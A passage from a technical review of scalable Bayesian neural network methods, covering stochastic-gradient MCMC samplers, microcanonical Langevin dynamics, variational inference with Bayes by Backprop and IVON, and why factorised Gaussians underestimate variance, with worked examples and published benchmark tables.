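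Friction limits how far momentum carries the sampler. Chen and colleagues suggest values of $f$ such as 0.01 or 0.1, at which the velocity fades over roughly 100 or 10 steps, respectively. Izmailov and colleagues' HMC trajectories kept their momentum for 70,248 steps.

### Betancourt's objection

In *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling*, Betancourt (2015) considers that loss a decisive objection to running HMC on mini-batches. He argues that mini-batches either destroy HMC's long, consistent trajectories or prevent the user from making the error as small as they like by taking smaller steps.

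If the sampler uses one batch for an entire trajectory, it follows the posterior for that batch, scaled up to the size of the full data. Smaller steps only make it follow this wrong distribution more precisely. Betancourt's example estimates the mean of 500 numbers that have a standard deviation of 2, which gives a true posterior with a standard deviation of 0.09. A batch of 10 numbers gives a posterior with the same standard deviation, but its centre is typically about seven standard deviations from the true one. With a batch of 250, the centre is still about one standard deviation off, and the computation is only halved. In general, the distance is about $\sqrt{N/n - 1}$ standard deviations, or 22 for batches of 100 from 50,000 examples.

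Using a new batch at every step helps, because the errors partly cancel. What remains over a trajectory of length $\tau$ and $L$ steps is mainly

$$\tau \left(\nabla E - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\nabla \tilde{E}_{l}\right)$$

where $\nabla\tilde{E}_l$ is the gradient from the batch at step $l$. The step size does not appear in this expression. Smaller steps reduce the error only by fitting more batches into the same trajectory, so that their average gets closer to the full gradient, and that means processing more data. Betancourt found that the bias grew quickly with the number of dimensions, even when he gave the batch version smaller steps to equalise the computation. He expects subsampling to work only when the data are highly redundant relative to the model, and most neural networks have more weights than training examples.

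The mini-batch errors cancel completely, by symmetry, if a trajectory uses every batch once and then all of them again in reverse order. Betancourt rejected this as a way to save computation because each trajectory has to read the whole data set twice. The scheme also behaves like an ordinary integrator with its step size multiplied by the number of batches.

Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024) built a practical sampler on this mirrored order in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*. They add friction and injected noise and skip the accept/reject step, so they can collect samples in the middle of a sweep. The bias in averages shrinks with the square of the step size, rather than in proportion to it as with randomly drawn batches, so halving the step cuts the bias by a factor of four instead of two. The proof assumes a posterior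 with a single, strictly bowl-shaped valley, which a neural network's posterior is not, so Paulin and colleagues use the method to explore the surroundings of individual modes.

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Energy Conserving Subsampling* (2017) repeats Betancourt's warning about naive subsampling and proposes two versions of subsampled HMC meant to avoid the problem.

### Is the bias the main problem?

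Sommer and Rügamer argue that, at a sufficiently small step size, a poor starting point and too few samples cause more error than the bias from omitting the accept/reject step. Restoring that step in a large network would make the sampler reject nearly every proposal, and averages over the few accepted samples would be noisy.

Their argument concerns the error from finite steps, which is also tiny in the single-weight example. Betancourt's objection is about batch noise, which causes a much larger error. Still, the example supports their broader point that exploration is the bottleneck. At a step size of 0.000000016, batch noise inflates the variance of a narrow weight by 10%. In 300 passes at that step size, a chain travels only about 0.05 along a direction of width 0.447, or about a ninth of the width. The resulting underestimate of the uncertainty is far more serious than a 10% excess.

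Two modifications aim to speed up exploration. Preconditioning gives each weight its own step size. In Welling and Teh's version, a matrix $M$ multiplies both the gradient and the variance of the injected noise:

$$\Delta w = \frac{\varepsilon}{2} M \tilde{g} + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \varepsilon M)$$

where $\tilde{g}$ is the batch gradient of the log posterior. If $M$ is diagonal and its entries match the squared widths of the posterior, the directions of width 0.0045 and 0.447 take the same number of steps to cross, and the 10,000-fold difference in the table disappears. Nobody knows these widths in advance, so practical versions estimate a scale for each weight from recent gradients, as the optimiser RMSprop does. A version of SGHMC that Springenberg and colleagues published in 2016 works this way and has become a standard baseline. If $M$ changes as the weights move, the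 update strictly needs a correction term. Most large-scale samplers omit it because it costs too much, which adds a further bias.

Cyclical SGLD, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, varies the step size instead. Each cycle begins with large steps, which can carry the weights to a new region, and then shrinks them so that the sampler can sample that region more accurately. The large steps violate the condition on batch noise, so the method keeps samples only from the later part of each cycle. The user has to choose the largest and smallest steps, the number of cycles and the share of each cycle to run before collecting samples.

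### Using batch noise as the sampler's noise

SGLD and SGHMC need injected noise much larger than the batch noise, which forces small steps. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, tried to use the batch noise as the only source of randomness.

They started from microcanonical Langevin dynamics, a sampler in which the weights move at constant speed and the gradient only turns the direction of travel. Writing $u$ for the direction, a vector of length 1, and $d$ for the number of weights, the motion is

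$$dw = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^\top)\left(\frac{\nabla \log p(w \mid D)}{d-1}\,dt + \kappa\,dW\right)$$

The factor $I - uu^\top$ removes any change along $u$, which keeps the length of $u$ at 1. The last term is random noise of strength $\kappa$. Because the noise changes only the direction of motion and not the speed, the method needs no friction, and in continuous time it samples the correct distribution for any value of $\kappa$. The naive mini-batch version drops the noise term and relies on the randomness of the batches instead.

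That works if the batch noise is equally strong in every direction. Sommer and colleagues proved that otherwise the sampler no longer settles into the posterior. Adding the noise at the start of each step makes $u$ drift. With equal noise, the drift is proportional to the gradient of $u_1^2 + \dots + u_d^2$, which is always 1, so the drift is zero. With unequal noise, the squares have different weights, so the drift does not cancel. The proof covers continuous time, and the paper gives only a sketch for finite steps.

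The effect was measured on three artificial ten-dimensional distributions whose exact averages are known. The table shows the results for a normal distribution that is much wider in some directions than in others. The bias is the squared error in the average of $w^2$, divided by the true variance of $w^2$. Each method ran ten chains of a million samples at the best step size from a grid. The microcanonical sampler with exact gradients had a bias of 0.0001.

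| Batch noise | Microcanonical, naive | SGLD | SGHMC | Microcanonical, preconditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.095 | 0.006 |
| Different for each weight | 0.245 | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.038 |
| Different and correlated | 0.502 | 0.189 | 0.235 | 0.055 |
| Varying with position | 0.157 | 0.328 | 0.331 | 0.093 |

The naive sampler is the best of the four under equal noise but the worst, by a factor of more than two, under correlated noise. The preconditioned version divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its standard deviation, which roughly evens out the noise, and it has by far the lowest bias in the table's three realistic rows. On a banana-shaped target with correlated noise, however, its bias of 0.070 was practically the same as SGLD's 0.074. Even in the table's best row for uneven noise, the bias is several hundred times that of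 exact gradients.

On networks with about 700 weights, the preconditioned sampler came close to the full-data microcanonical ensemble from the 2025 paper, but only when it made as many passes over the data. With equal passes on an aerofoil noise data set, it reached a log-likelihood of 0.633, compared with 0.665 for the full-data method and 0.177 for SGHMC. (Log-likelihoods can be positive here because densities can exceed 1.) With the same number of steps as the full-data method, and therefore fewer passes, it reached 0.438. Mini-batches saved no computation here, as Betancourt would have predicted, although full-data gradients take little compute on data sets this small.

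### Divergence and the tuning rule

Preconditioning did not keep the sampler stable on a larger network, a ResNet-7 image classifier with 428,000 weights. Both the naive and the preconditioned sampler diverged on CIFAR-10, while SGHMC remained stable. Sommer and colleagues tried several step sizes and schedules without success. Steps that were too large sent the weights into regions of very low probability, and with steps small enough to avoid this, the sampler explored too slowly.

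Their solution uses the energy. As in HMC, any change in it during a step is a numerical error, so it gives a running measure of whether the step size is too large. The sampler does the following at every step:

1. It computes the absolute energy error and updates a running mean and standard deviation of past errors.
2. It fits a Gamma distribution, a standard distribution for positive and skewed quantities, to that mean and standard deviation.
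3. If the error lies above the distribution's 98th percentile, it returns to the previous weights and resets the momentum to zero.
4. It shrinks the step size by 2% if the error is in roughly the top 7% of the distribution, and enlarges it by 2% if the error is in the bottom 3%.

The asymmetry in the last rule makes the step size drift downwards. The reset resembles an accept/reject step, but it ignores the probability of the new weights, so it cannot guarantee that the samples follow the right distribution. It is still essential in practice. When Sommer and colleagues removed it from a ResNet-18 run, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, the level of random guessing among its ten classes.

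Using this rule, they compared the tuned sampler with three alternatives on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class dataset of larger photographs. They used a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with 22 million weights. Every chain started from a trained network. The ResNet-18 results average eight chains, each run for 15,000 steps, or roughly 150 passes over the data.

| Method | ResNet-18: log-likelihood | ResNet-18: accuracy | Transformer: log-likelihood | Transformer: accuracy |
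|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 89.95% | −0.986 | 76.88% |
| SGHMC | −0.291 | 91.04% | −0.784 | 75.78% |
| Cyclical SGLD | −0.258 | 91.40% | −0.782 | 76.38% |
| Microcanonical, preconditioned and tuned | −0.260 | 91.35% | −0.771 | 77.32% |

On CIFAR-10, the sampler from Sommer and colleagues is about level with cyclical SGLD, which is slightly ahead on both scores in the table, but by less than the variation between repeated runs. Sommer and colleagues write that their sampler matches or outperforms the other samplers there on all metrics. On the transformer, the new sampler leads in log-likelihood by a small margin over the other two samplers and a large one over the deep ensemble. Sampling the ResNet-18 took about 10% longer than training it.

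### Sensitivity to the step size

The main practical claim for the tuned sampler is that users don't need to search carefully for a step size. The evidence is strongest on nanoGPT, a small language model with 10.8 million weights that predicts Shakespeare in modern English one character at a time. Its score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next character, so lower is better. Sommer and colleagues tried four initial step sizes spanning a factor of 1,000 and ran four chains for each.

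| Initial step size | SGHMC | Microcanonical, preconditioned and tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 4.37 | 4.35 |
| 0.00002 | 4.34 | 4.35 |
| 0.0002 | 4.26 | 4.30 |
| 0.002 | 10.90 | 4.45 |

The corresponding deep ensembles scored between 4.42 and 4.49. SGHMC gives the best single result, but its performance collapses at the largest step size, where the tuned sampler still does about as well as the ensemble.

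The results for the transformer are less favourable. The tuned sampler's log-likelihood was −0.771 at an initial step size of 0.15, as shown above, but −0.893 at 0.10. At 0.20 it was −1.059, worse than the deep ensemble. SGHMC stayed between −0.784 and −0.824 over a threefold range of step sizes. Cyclical SGLD diverged when its largest step was 0.000005 or more. The automatic rule therefore prevents the worst failures, but a search over step sizes still matters, and the recommended recipe includes one.

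### What the scores measure

The experiments on networks all score predictions, and none measures how close the samples are to the true posterior, which nobody knows for a network of this size. Sommer and colleagues warn that a high log-likelihood does not imply a faithful posterior. A sampler that stays near its trained starting points can beat a deep ensemble simply because it averages more networks. A direct test needs a reference, so a later section judges SGLD and SGHMC against the HMC samples.

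The same caution applies to the largest networks in this literature. Paulin and colleagues report better calibration with mirrored batches than with ordinary training or stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from late in a training run into one network. Sommer and Rügamer list a result from that work for a convolutional network with 73 million weights. Calibration error fell from 0.014 with weight averaging to 0.005 with mirrored batches, and average negative log-likelihood fell from 0.56 to 0.31. Sommer and Rügamer give the data set as CIFAR-10, but Paulin and colleagues mention only clothing pictures, celebrity faces and chest X-rays in their abstract, so the label is doubtful.

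*Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) presents software that treats ordinary training and mini-batch sampling as one algorithm with an adjustable amount of noise. The algorithm samples the posterior when the noise is at full strength and becomes gradient descent when the noise is zero. A deep ensemble is then a set of parallel samplers with the noise set to zero. Adding the noise to each member and shrinking the step size over time makes the ensemble converge to the posterior in the limit of an infinitely long run. Each step requires the same computation as in training.

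Their experiment used SGHMC to sample only some of Llama 3's weights, with the aim of detecting text unlike the model's training data. Several sampled networks let a user separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, which a single trained network does not. According to Sommer and Rügamer's summary, the detection score rose from 0.80 with ordinary training to 0.95. This score is the chance that the model assigns higher uncertainty to a random unfamiliar text than to a random familiar one. The loss on ordinary English text got slightly worse, from 4.20 to 4.40.

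## Why is variational inference hard to train on large networks?

Variational inference avoids the long random walks of MCMC by using gradient descent to fit a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, to the posterior. In principle this takes little more computation than ordinary training. But for more than a decade after Graves published a general version in 2011, variational training of large networks gave worse predictions than ordinary training, took far more computation, or both. The main obstacles are the memory needed to store a detailed Gaussian, very noisy gradients, and an objective in which the prior can outweigh the data.

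### The evidence lower bound

Call the approximation $q(w)$. The usual measure of its distance from the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under $q$ of the log ratio between the two densities:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid D)\big]$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Substituting Bayes' rule for $p(w \mid D)$ and rearranging gives

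$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big)}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big)$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so any change to $q$ that raises the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the distance to the posterior by the same amount. We can therefore reduce this distance without computing $p(D)$. The ELBO has a data term, which rewards fitting the training set, and a prior term, which penalises distance from the prior.

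In the two-weight network from the first section, $\log p(D)$ is about −1.61. If $q$ is the prior, the prior term is zero and the ELBO is −3.01, which is 1.40 nats below $\log p(D)$. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. If $q$ instead gives both weights independent normal distributions with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.6, the data term rises by 1.86 nats and the prior term subtracts 1.19, so the ELBO rises to −2.35.

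### Bayes by Backprop

The expectation in the data term has no closed form for a neural network, so training has to estimate it from samples. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, built on Graves's method and showed how to get unbiased gradients with ordinary backpropagation. Their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, stores two numbers per weight, a mean $\mu$ and a value $\rho$ that sets the standard deviation through $\sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$, which is always positive. Each update works as follows:

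1. Draw a standard normal number $\epsilon$ for every weight.
2. Set each weight to $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$.
3. Run the network with these weights on a mini-batch and compute the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood plus the batch's share of the prior term.
4. Backpropagate to get the slope $g$ of the loss with respect to each weight.
5. Move $\mu$ against $g$, and move $\sigma$ (by way of $\rho$) against $g\epsilon$. Both also receive a small contribution from the prior term.

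Suppose a weight has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and the random draw is $\epsilon = 1.2$. The network then runs with $w = 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1.2 = 0.62$. If the loss has slope 2 there, the update lowers the mean in proportion to 2 and the standard deviation in proportion to $2 \times 1.2 = 2.4$. The standard deviation shrinks because the loss was rising in the direction of the perturbation. Over many draws, weights that the loss is sensitive to end up with small standard deviations. The prior term pulls the other standard deviations back towards the prior's.

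Graves gave each of the $M$ mini-batches in a pass $1/M$ of the prior term. Blundell and colleagues preferred a schedule that gave the first batch about half of the term, the second a quarter, and so on, so that the prior dominates early in each pass and the data later.

On handwritten digits, the test error depended heavily on the prior. With a plain Gaussian prior, it rose from 1.82% with 400 units per layer to 2.04% with 1,200, slightly worse than the 1.88% from ordinary training. A prior that mixes a wide Gaussian with a very narrow one lowered the error to 1.32%, about the same as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Each iteration took about twice as long as with dropout.

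### 250 terabytes of covariance

Bayes by Backprop uses a factorised Gaussian, since a full Gaussian is impractical for large networks. A full Gaussian for ResNet-18 has 63 trillion values, which would take up roughly 250 terabytes at four bytes each. Drawing samples would also require factorising the covariance matrix, which takes about $5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or more than five days on a machine that performs $10^{15}$ per second. A factorised Gaussian needs only 22.4 million numbers, about 90 megabytes, but this is still twice as many learnable parameters as the ordinary network has, which Gillis and Trappenberg count as a drawback.

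Several compromises keep some of the correlations. The most direct adds a few shared directions to a factorised Gaussian:

$$w = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon + V z, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d), \quad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_K)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $V$ has one row per weight and $K$ columns, each a direction in which many weights move together. With $K = 20$, the approximation for ResNet-18 needs about 246 million numbers, or one gigabyte. That is manageable, but the approximation captures correlations along only 20 of 11.2 million directions.

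In 2016, Louizos and Welling proposed another option, which treats each layer's weights as a matrix and stores one covariance for its rows and one for its columns. The largest layers in ResNet-18 have 2.4 million weights each. A full covariance for one of them has 2.8 trillion entries, while the row and column version has about 10.8 million. This version ignores correlations between layers and requires the covariance between any two weights in a layer to be the product of a row term and a column term.

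Other researchers simplified the factorised Gaussian instead. In 2020 Świątkowski and colleagues found that after training, a layer's table of standard deviations is close to low-rank, so a few row factors and column factors can approximately reproduce it. For a layer of 512 by 512 weights, two factors of each kind take 2,048 numbers instead of 262,144. Using these factors saved memory and made the gradients less noisy, without hurting predictions.

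A factorised Gaussian cannot represent correlations between weights, a limitation the next section examines. Its training problems would remain even if this limitation did not matter.

### Noisy gradients

The noise is worst for the spreads. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 along some weight, the weight's standard deviation is 0.01, and the slope at its mean, as measured on one mini-batch, is 0.5. The estimated gradient for the spread is

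$$g\epsilon = (0.5 + 0.01\,\epsilon)\,\epsilon$$

Its average, the signal, is 0.01. Its standard deviation, the noise, is about 0.5, which is 50 times larger, so averaging 2,500 independent draws only reduces the noise to the size of the signal. In a real network, perturbing millions of other weights also changes $g$, which adds more noise.

Larger mini-batches help less than expected if all examples in the batch share one draw of the weights. Let $V$ be the gradient variance for a single example and $c$ the correlation between two examples that share a draw. The average over a batch of $n$ has variance

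$$V\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,c\right)$$

With $n = 100$ and $c = 0.5$, the variance is $0.505\,V$. Drawing separate weights for each example removes the correlation from the weight noise and reduces the variance to $0.01\,V$. However, drawing a million weights for each of 100 examples takes a lot of time and memory.

Local reparameterisation, which Kingma, Salimans and Welling introduced in 2015, gives each example its own noise without drawing the weights. A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the weights are independent normals, the sum is also normal, so the algorithm can draw it directly. For inputs 1 and 2, weight means 0.5 and 0.1, and standard deviations 0.1 and 0.2, the sum has mean 0.7 and variance $1 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.04 = 0.17$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs 1,000 random numbers per example instead of a million. The method is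 exact only if each weight acts once per example. In a convolutional layer, the same weights act at every position in the image, so the outputs are correlated and drawing them independently is only an approximation.

Flipout, from Wen and colleagues in 2018, also works for convolutions. It draws one perturbation of the weights per batch and multiplies it by a different random pattern of plus and minus signs for each example. A normal perturbation is symmetric around zero, so flipping signs leaves its distribution unchanged but makes the noise largely uncorrelated across examples. The layer has to process the mean weights and the perturbation separately, which roughly doubles the computation.

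A third approach avoids sampling by passing a mean and a covariance through the network layer by layer, treating each layer's output as Gaussian. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) derives exact formulas for one layer with several common activation functions. On a variational network, the KL divergence between the method's predicted output distribution and that of heavy sampling was about a tenth of an earlier sampling-free method's. Errors still accumulate over several layers, and Kuang and Lin construct a small network on which their method's error is arbitrarily large. The size of the covariance matrix also grows with the square of the layer's width.

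Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2025), in *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction*, tried to reduce gradient noise by periodically computing a gradient on a much larger batch and using it to correct the small-batch gradients. This sped up logistic regression considerably. On a GPT-2 language model with 125 million weights, it lowered the final perplexity from 18.0 to 17.4, but tripling the batch size used the same amount of computation and gave similar results.

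### The prior term outweighs the data

Perfect gradients would not solve the next problem, which is the objective itself. For a weight with approximate posterior $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$ and prior $\mathcal{N}(0, s^2)$, the prior term is

$$\log\frac{s}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

A weight adds half a nat to the KL divergence from the prior if its mean moves by one prior standard deviation and its width stays the same. It adds about the same if its mean stays at zero and its width narrows to 40% of the prior's. These are modest changes, but ResNet-18 has 11.2 million weights, so half a nat each adds up to 5.6 million nats, or 112 nats for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. By comparison, a model that ignores the image and gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of only $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats per image.

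Even a perfect fit can therefore reduce the loss by at most 2.3 nats per image, or 115,000 in total, compared with uniform guessing. That is about 0.01 nats per weight, enough to move each weight by 0.14 prior standard deviations. A factorised Gaussian that maximises the ELBO must keep nearly all the weights close to the prior, where they contribute mostly noise. The imbalance between the prior term and the likelihood grows with the number of weights per training example, which fits the rising error that Blundell and colleagues saw in wider networks with a Gaussian prior. The imbalance is less extreme on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. At half a nat per weight, a ResNet-50 with 25.6 million weights has a prior term of 10 nats per image, compared with a loss of 6.9 nats for uniform guessing.

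Practitioners usually respond by shrinking the prior term. They minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\text{average loss per example}] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ equal to the number of training examples $N$ gives the true ELBO, and a larger value shrinks the prior term. In the CIFAR-10 example, $\lambda = 10N$ reduces the 112 nats to 11, and $\lambda = 100N$ reduces them to 1.1. The optimum is then no longer the best approximation to the original posterior but to a sharper one, which a later section covers.

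### Natural gradients and IVON

Ordinary gradient descent is also a poor match for the parameters of a distribution, because the same step can change one distribution far more than another. Moving the mean of a normal distribution by 0.1 gives a KL divergence between the old and new versions of 0.005 nats if the standard deviation is 1. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the divergence is 50 nats and the two versions barely overlap. Natural-gradient methods measure the size of a step by how much the distribution changes. Mohan and Scaife (2025) trace the derivation in *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies*. For a Gaussian, the natural gradient turns into a Newton step, which divides the slope by the curvature and sets the precision (one over the variance) from the same curvature.

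*Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) argues that the method is practical because it resembles Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks. According to the paper, people had blamed the objective, the ELBO, after getting poor results from applying ordinary optimisers directly to it.

The most widely used version is IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, designed as a drop-in replacement for Adam. It keeps a mean $m$ and a curvature estimate $h$ for each weight. At each step it does the following:

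1. It draws weights $w = m + \sigma\epsilon$ and computes the mini-batch gradient $\hat{g}$ there.
2. It estimates the curvature as $\hat{h} = \hat{g}\,(w - m)/\sigma^2$.
3. It updates running averages $g$ and $h$ of the two estimates. A small correction keeps the variance positive even if $\hat{h}$ is negative.
4. It updates the mean, with learning rate $\alpha$ and weight decay $\delta$, by

$$m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,\frac{g + \delta m}{h + \delta}$$

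5. It sets $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{\lambda(h + \delta)}$.

Step 2 works because the gradient of a curved loss changes in proportion to the displacement. If the curvature is $c$, the gradient at $w$ contains the term $c\,(w - m)$, and multiplying this term by $(w - m)/\sigma^2$ and averaging gives $c$. An earlier natural-gradient method, VOGN, had to square each training example's gradient separately. Training a ResNet-20 took 0.68 hours with VOGN and 0.38 hours with IVON, which took the same time as ordinary optimisers.

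Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet for 200 passes through the data, with $\lambda = N$. In the table, SGD is stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and AdamW is the standard form of Adam with weight decay.

| Method | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | −1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6% | −0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | −0.884 | 0.035 |
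| IVON, average of 64 samples | 77.5% | −0.869 | 0.022 |

The gain in accuracy over SGD, the stronger baseline, is 0.8 percentage points. Most of this gain comes from the mean weights. Averaging over samples mainly improves calibration and requires 64 network runs per image.

The language-model results were the first of their kind. Shen and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2 on 49 billion tokens of web text, and IVON beat AdamW each time:

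| GPT-2 weights | Perplexity, AdamW | Perplexity, IVON | Training hours, AdamW | Training hours, IVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 37.5 | 44.7 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | not listed | not listed |

Shen and colleagues describe IVON's computation as nearly identical to AdamW's, but IVON took about 20% longer on the two smaller models. They attribute the extra time to sampling and unoptimised code. Sampling improved perplexity further only with more than eight samples.

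IVON also improved on Bayes by Backprop. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.1% with Bayes by Backprop, 91.9% with SGD and 92.7% with IVON. A deep ensemble of five SGD networks reached 93.6%, and an ensemble of five IVON networks reached 94.4%.

### Does IVON learn the spreads?

IVON reached 94.3% accuracy with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and $\lambda = N$, although the calculation with 112 nats per image suggests that it should fail. Judging by the published settings, it probably succeeded because training stops long before the spreads reach the ELBO's optimum.

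IVON averages its curvature estimates over about 100,000 steps because they are as noisy as the gradients for the spreads. In the earlier example, with curvature 1, a single estimate has a standard deviation of about 50, and averaging over that many steps reduces it to about 0.1. But 200 passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 50 amount to only 200,000 steps. At the optimum, a weight that has no effect on the loss would have the prior's standard deviation, which is 0.32 with these settings. IVON starts the weight's standard deviation at 0.006, and after 200,000 steps it has grown to only about 0.017. Such a weight still adds almost no noise to the network, so the mean weights can fit the data much as they would in ordinary training.

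If so, accuracy should depend heavily on the starting value of $h$, and it does. When Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.7% with a starting value of 0.5 and 86.7% with 0.01. With 0.001, which makes the initial noise much larger, it was 9.9%, no better than guessing.

*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) found the same pattern in a language model with seven billion weights. After fine-tuning on about two million examples, fewer than 8% of the curvature values differed from their common starting value by more than 10%. Loading these learned values into the next stage of training made almost no difference. However, replacing the spreads with fixed noise of the same overall size brought the method's best variant below the AdamW baseline, so the spreads were of some use.

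### IVON in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent uses of variational inference fine-tune existing models, and they shrink the prior term far more than the ImageNet experiment did. The last column shows $\lambda$ divided by the number of training examples.

| Study | Task | Training examples | $\lambda$ | Shrinkage of the prior term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | ImageNet from scratch | 1.28 million | 1.28 million | 1 |
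| Mohan and Scaife | Radio galaxies | $N$ | $10N$ | 10 |
| Chen | Questions about audio | 8,100 | 10 million | 1,200 |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 17,000 | 1 billion | 59,000 |

The last figure overstates the difference, since the model learns from many long answers to each mathematics problem. Even so, a model trained this way is much closer to a single trained network with a little noise than to a Bayesian posterior.

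The benefits are mostly in calibration. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (Chen, 2026) applied IVON to an audio-language model with three billion weights, using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains only small added matrices. Averaged over three sets of questions, calibration error was 0.162 with AdamW and 0.100 with IVON using eight samples, while accuracy was almost the same, at 80.1% and 80.4%. With four or fewer samples, predictions could be worse than with the mean weights alone. In the radio galaxy study, IVON was better calibrated than Bayes by Backprop and even HMC, but unlike HMC, it could not reliably recognise images from a different telescope.

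In reinforcement learning, Venkatkrishna and colleagues used sampled weights to make a model try more varied solutions. With one weight sample per step, the Olmo-3 model averaged 42.7% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.0% for AdamW. Using four samples within each group of answers raised the average to 44.0%, with a standard error of about 0.5 points. The four-sample variant took about 1.5 times as long to run as the baseline, and it scored zero with ten times more noise in the variance ($\lambda = 10^8$).

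Some of the 2024 gains have shrunk when repeated. Daheim and colleagues, who include several of IVON's developers, again found that IVON slightly outperformed AdamW on GPT-2 (perplexity 18.0 against 18.4). But on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, SGD, AdamW and IVON performed similarly.

IVON also needs its own tuning. Shen and colleagues found that it works poorly with batch normalisation, a standard component of image classifiers, and used a different normalisation layer on ImageNet. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) and the GPT-2 experiments limit the size of each update to keep training stable. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) suggests as a rule of thumb that the learning rate times the starting curvature should be about 0.01 for three models that answer questions about images.

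IVON can fail even on a tiny network. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested it without mini-batches on a network with 83 weights and 200 training examples. IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds, despite an exhaustive search for good settings. The best run that converged fitted the training data better than the competing method did, but IVON's typical predictions outside the range of the data were worse.

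## What can a factorised Gaussian not represent?

Even the factorised Gaussian with the highest possible ELBO cannot represent the posterior's correlations between weights. In small models, this distorts the spread of the weights and predictions. In very wide networks, the best factorised Gaussian can fail to depend on the training data at all.

### Two correlated weights

If a linear model with two weights, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, is trained only on inputs with $x_2 = -x_1$, the data determine only the difference $w_1 - w_2$. Raising both weights by the same amount leaves the fit unchanged, so the weights are positively correlated in the posterior. Suppose each weight has a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is $\rho = 0.95$.

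If the factorised Gaussian $q$ gives each weight the correct mean and a variance of $\psi$, its KL divergence from the posterior $p$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\psi}{1-\rho^2} - 2\log\psi + \log(1-\rho^2) - 2\right)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\psi$ to zero gives $\psi = 1 - \rho^2 = 0.0975$. The best factorised Gaussian therefore keeps only 9.75% of each weight's true variance. This is the variance of $w_1$ when $w_2$ is fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from not knowing $w_2$.

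$q$ is narrow because this direction of the KL divergence averages over draws from $q$. An independent Gaussian with the correct variance of 1 would often draw settings such as $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -1$, where the posterior density is $e^{-20}$ times its peak, and each such draw adds a large penalty. Missing settings that are likely under the posterior adds no direct penalty, because $q$ rarely draws them. The divergence is 8.09 nats for a variance of 1 and 1.16 nats for 0.0975.

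$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ averages over the posterior instead, which swaps these two numbers exactly and favours the correct variance. But that average requires draws from the posterior, which variational inference is meant to avoid.

Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, proved that when the posterior is Gaussian, the best factorised Gaussian never overestimates the variance of any single weight, and underestimates at least one if any weights are correlated. The problem can grow with the number of weights. If every pair has a correlation of 0.95, the approximation keeps 9.75% of each weight's variance when there are two weights, and close to 5% when there are very many. In the same limit, the KL divergence per weight goes to zero, so a fit can look excellent by that measure while every variance is 20 times too small. On several non-Gaussian posteriors, they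 also found that the variances shrank on average, but not for every variable.

### Predictions can be too uncertain near the data

Variances that are too small for every weight do not make every prediction too confident. If both weights in the example have a prior variance of 1.95, the variances of the model's output are:

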